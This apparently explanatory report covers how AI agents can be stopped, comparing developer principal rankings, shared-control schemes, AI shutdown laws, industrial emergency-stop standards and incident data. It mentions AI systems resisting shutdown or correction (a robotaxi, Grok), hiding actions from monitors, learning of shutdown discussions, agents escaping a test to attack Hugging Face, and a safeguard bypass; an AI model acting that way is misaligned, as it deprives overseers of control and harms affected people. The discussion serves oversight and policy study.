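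A spending limit can take many values, so the choice of rule matters. Suppose three people want limits of 100, 200 and 600 dollars, and the gate takes the average, which is 300. The person who wants 200 can get about 233 by asking for 0. If the gate takes the middle proposal instead, the result is 200, and nobody can bring it closer to what they want by exaggerating. Choosing a rule is harder when the agent has to judge a whole plan with many consequences, so it is simpler to keep control variables out of that judgement and set them by a fixed rule.

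### How model developers rank the parties

The companies that train AI models publish their own rankings. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec both distinguish the model developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the user. (Anthropic calls the second of these the operator, and OpenAI calls it the developer. For the shop's agent, it is the shop.)

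| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order | Anthropic, the deploying company, the user | OpenAI's rules, the deploying company, the user |
| Limits on the order | Not strict; the deploying company can't remove certain protections for users | Neither the deploying company nor the user can override the highest rules |
| Stopping | The model should not undermine its principals' ability to stop it; Anthropic's official processes settle disagreements about safety | The model should not pursue avoiding shutdown as a goal of its own; autonomous work needs a time limit |

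Both rankings put the model's developer above the shop, so the developer can forbid uses that a customer would allow. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests for more caution. This asymmetry resembles the rule that one party can stop the system but a quorum must agree to restart it.

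Neither document provides a complete rule for the shop. If the user orders a stop and the operator has told the agent to finish the task, OpenAI's ordinary ranking would presumably favour the operator. But the shop's own table gives the user the right to set r to 0, and the shop can enforce that right at its gate, however the model ranks the two instructions. The published rules describe only how the developers want their models to behave, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that models don't yet apply such rankings reliably, even explicit ones.

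A developer can also stop an agent by withdrawing its model, however the agent behaves. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A shop that depended on one of them would have found its agent off, though nobody there had touched r. A guarantee that the shop can always stop its agent therefore doesn't ensure that it can keep the agent running.

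### Whose control is guaranteed

"Human control" can therefore describe very different arrangements. If the guarantee is only that *some* human can stop the agent, the operator, the user and the public may all be unable to. A guarantee that each of three named people can stop it is much stronger, but it still doesn't cover the other people the agent affects, such as the shop's customers.

Critch and Krueger favour involving more than one group partly because any one group may accept risks that others would reject. If two institutions govern a system and a public disaster would harm both, two institutions have a reason to prevent it instead of one. They suggest that an institution worried about another's plans could trade some direct control over its own technology for similar control over the other's. This might also weaken the pressure to race, since a group that shares control of a system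 has less need to build a competing one first.

One way to enforce such an agreement is to require passwords from several parties before a system runs. Critch and Krueger also discuss physically dividing a trained system so that each party holds a component the others need. Each party can then stop the system by withholding its component. This guarantee holds only if nobody has kept a complete copy or can train a replacement.

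Committees have to discuss whether to use their power, and the system may learn about the discussion. Critch and Krueger describe a member who suspects that the system is misaligned but hesitates to propose a shutdown. A system that learns of a rejected proposal could make a later shutdown harder. They recommend meetings that the system can't observe. The any-one rule reduces this risk, because the member can stop the system first and explain afterwards.

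The most important party in a sharing arrangement may be the one that can change it. Making the power to stop the agent revocable protects against abuse, but a party that can revoke the others' power can leave itself as the only one able to stop the agent. In DCL-PC, that party has second-order control. At the shop, suppose the operator can remove the security officer and the user from the list of people who may set r to 0. Then the guarantee that any of the three can stop the agent holds only while the operator keeps the other two on the list. For the security officer's power to survive a dispute with the operator, changing the list must require the officer's agreement.

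## What laws and standards require

A company can't change a statute the way it can change its own list of who may stop an agent. A rule about stopping AI systems should specify the same things as any specification of a control variable: what can be stopped, who may order it, how fast it must stop, what state the system must end in, and how to verify that it worked. The table compares two laws, a vetoed bill and a bill now before the US Congress on these points.

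| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Korea, Article 60 | California, SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | a high-risk AI system | an "intelligent information" technology or service | training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | the model's output, user access or the whole system |
| Who may order it | the people assigned to oversee the system | the head of any central government agency | the developer | the US Secretary of Homeland Security |
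| Time limit | none | none | "promptly" | none for the stop itself |
| End state | "a safe state", undefined | none | the listed operations have ceased | depends on the order |
| Evidence | documents written before sale | none | a written protocol for shutdowns | confirmation by the company, then an official audit |
| Status | adopted, applies from December 2027 | in force | vetoed in September 2024 | introduced in July 2026, not enacted |

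### Europe's stop button

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build this in. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button, and that the Act doesn't define a safe state or how a system reaches one.

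Other articles add slower ways to stop a system. An organisation using an AI system must suspend it if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. A national authority can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days. For comparison, the shop's worst-case stopping time with ordinary credentials was 437 seconds.

The provider shows compliance mainly on paper, by assessing the oversight measures in its technical documentation and explaining them in the instructions for use. This is evidence that the stop button works at the time of sale, which is closer to *able now* than to *always able*. Recital 73 of the Act comes closer to *always able* because it calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override. But recitals only help to interpret a law and don't impose duties.

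Article 14 also sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule restricts what people do with the system's output, but the system can go on producing matches. The Act requires separate checks but not separate evidence, so the second check adds little if both people look at the same blurred photograph. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where many such systems are likely to operate.

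Article 14 does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that belong to regulated products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the same dates, citing the Council of the EU's announcement of June 2026. It also explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or serves one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The shop's agent corrects stock levels and emails customers, so it would probably fall outside Article 14 even after 2027.

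### Korea's emergency shutdown

Under Article 60 (2020) of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or provider to activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

The same article allows the science minister only to recommend that companies have a shutdown function. An agency can therefore order a stop that nobody is able to carry out, and a company without the function might argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no institution to coordinate it, could work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement the shutdown. It also lets the minister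 order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension. Perez calls this the most complete allocation of responsibilities in any national law he examined.

### Two American bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model, and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to describe in advance when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether stopping the model might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

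The phrase "under the developer's control" makes the requirement achievable, but it excludes any copy that someone has downloaded and runs elsewhere. A full shutdown also covers only the model. If the shop's agent used such a model, the shutdown would not stop the program on the shop's server or any tool calls it had already issued.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. According to Perez, it went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Under the sponsor's draft of 13 July, the bill covers a company only if all of the following are true:

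- it operates an AI system that took more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing to develop, or a system that incorporates one;
- it offers this technology to others, for example as a hosted service;
- it earned at least 500 million dollars from such technology in the previous year.

The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system hiding a capability or action from a monitor. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer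 or operator didn't intend.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power over AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. However, the draft bill allows an order only after a covered incident has happened, even if the system is already known to be dangerous. Some covered incidents involve no damage, such as a system concealing one action from its monitor.

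The draft also excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exception makes sense, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, but it is unclear where it ends. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July. One could argue that the attack was part of the test, or that the agents' actions no longer counted as testing once they left the controlled environment. The bill would work better if it explicitly covered such cases.

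Of the four texts in the table, this one has the strongest rules on evidence. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, and disobeying it can cost up to $20 million a day.

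But the draft sets no deadline for the stop. It also says that a failure caused by a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. So a company whose off switch fails in an emergency because of a software bug might owe nothing if it fixes the bug in time.

### What a machine's stop button has to do

Standards for industrial machinery are much more exact. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it at the same device. Resetting must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to give a separate start command.

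These rules amount to a machine with three states. (The table is an illustration and not taken from the standard.)

| State | After "stop" | After "reset" | After "start" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | latched | running | running |
| Latched | latched | ready | latched |
| Ready | latched | ready | running |

If "stop" arrives together with another command, "stop" takes priority. The only way out of "latched" is a reset, and a reset leads only to "ready". The machine therefore has the safety property that, after every stop, it can't run again until someone resets it and someone then starts it. The latch also provides the memory the shop's gate needs if one person may stop the agent but two must agree to restart it.

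IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine reaches a controlled halt, then cuts it. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. For example, a saw whose brake needs electricity might be more dangerous under category 0. The shop's emergency stop resembles category 0, while its ordinary stop is closer to category 1.

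AI statutes don't specify most of what a shutdown control must do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, doesn't require a stop command to take priority over the system's other functions, or to stay in force until someone resets it. A provider could arguably comply with a button that halts an agent only until its scheduler starts the next task an hour later.

The machine standards can't be applied to AI agents unchanged. They are written for hazards that are in one place and end when the power is cut, whereas an agent may have copies on other servers and jobs waiting at other companies. Resetting "at the device" also has no obvious meaning for a program. The nearest equivalent is probably a reset command that only a person can give, through a channel the agent can't use. ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protective measures, never a replacement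 for them, and an agent's equivalent of a guard is the gate.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, applies the idea of control to AI directly. It is a technical specification, a type of ISO document for subjects that aren't yet ready for a full standard. It sets out a framework for the *controllability* of automated AI systems, which means that a human or another external party can intervene in how they work. It covers four areas:

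- whether the controller can observe the system's state, and how the system moves between states;
- how control passes from one party to another, and what the transfer costs;
- how to deal with uncertainty while the transfer is under way;
- how to verify and validate that control works.

AI statutes say little about any of these. The two-server example showed why observing the state matters. The transfer of control matters when someone has to take over a task that can't just stop. A right to take over at any moment is of little use if the person needs 30 seconds to understand the situation and the system can hold a safe course for only 10.

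A framework leaves numerical limits to the company that applies it. It can list handover time as a factor to consider, for example, but the company has to decide how long is acceptable. A company has to follow a framework only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about halting an AI system: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, Korea's two acts and Vietnam's law. He counts a provision if it empowers an authority to order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires that the system can be halted. The count is fairly generous because it includes Korea's power to order an end to a violation, which may force a company to stop providing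 its system.

Only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other laws provide for restricting a service or its use. California's act, for example, has a rule for when a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering the change, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

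Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, and no instrument provides for a halt at several of them at once. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. The reset rule specifies who may authorise a machine's return to service and on what evidence, but no instrument does this for an agent.

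Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have promised to delay or withhold models under some conditions, but Perez found no commitment in their safety frameworks to being able to halt a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard is more practical in one respect, because it requires the company's developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. An operator could compare those times with a deadline.

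### What stopped harmful systems, and what was missing

Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He had 1,400 incidents coded and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (about 80%).

That figure doesn't mean stop buttons fail 80% of the time. The database collects things that went wrong, so an agent that someone stopped in time is less likely to appear in it. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm was complete. He includes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, though there was hardly time for anyone to intervene.

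In most of the 241 incidents where a system was stopped, an institution stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, 340 had an available means of stopping it that nobody used. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that either the legal authority to use an existing means or the technology itself was missing.

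| Where a stop was possible but absent | Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Harm from information | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| All harms | 632 | 80% | 20% |
| Agentic systems only | 35 | 14% | 86% |

The last row overlaps with the others and matters most for agents, but it is based on few cases. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents like the shop's. Perez found only two incidents in the set in which a system resisted being stopped or corrected: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the Grok chatbot, which kept inserting a political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

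Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the first coding of the incidents. Their answers on what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using his own judgement and rules he had set before the final resolution. He also checked 24 incidents on which both models agreed, chosen mostly for being difficult, and changed the coding of 5.

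The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez had the models code cases of deepfakes and similar AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. He concedes that reliable screening isn't technically feasible, so a reader could count many of these cases as technical gaps.

His published check reverses only the 78 cases that this rule settled when the models disagreed. If those cases become technical, the legal share falls from 80% to 68%. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all of those became technical, the share would fall to 257 out of 632, or 41%. The result for agentic and physical cases would hold up better, because technical gaps already dominate there.

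### An order finer than the control

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 also shows what can happen when an order doesn't match the available control. Perez reconstructs the events from Anthropic's statements and press reports, because the government never published its order. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was open to the public, but classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

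On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

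This follows from how any access control works. An operator can't set different permissions for users the system can't tell apart, so barring every member of a set means also barring everyone the system can't distinguish from a member. If nothing on record reveals nationality, any user might be a foreign national, and the only setting certain to satisfy the order is "off" for everyone. A billing address wouldn't have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States.

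Anthropic was able to stop access to both models and did so quickly, but it didn't have the verified citizenship data it needed to apply the order more narrowly. It would have had to check every user's citizenship in advance, which is a lot of sensitive data to collect for an order that may never come. An authority that wants narrow stops would do better to find out beforehand which distinctions a company can make, and to word its orders in those terms.

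Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. No statute had set that condition for a restart, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't have set one either. The bill might not have allowed the order at all, because its covered incidents mostly concern what the system itself does rather than misuse by a user who gets around a safeguard.
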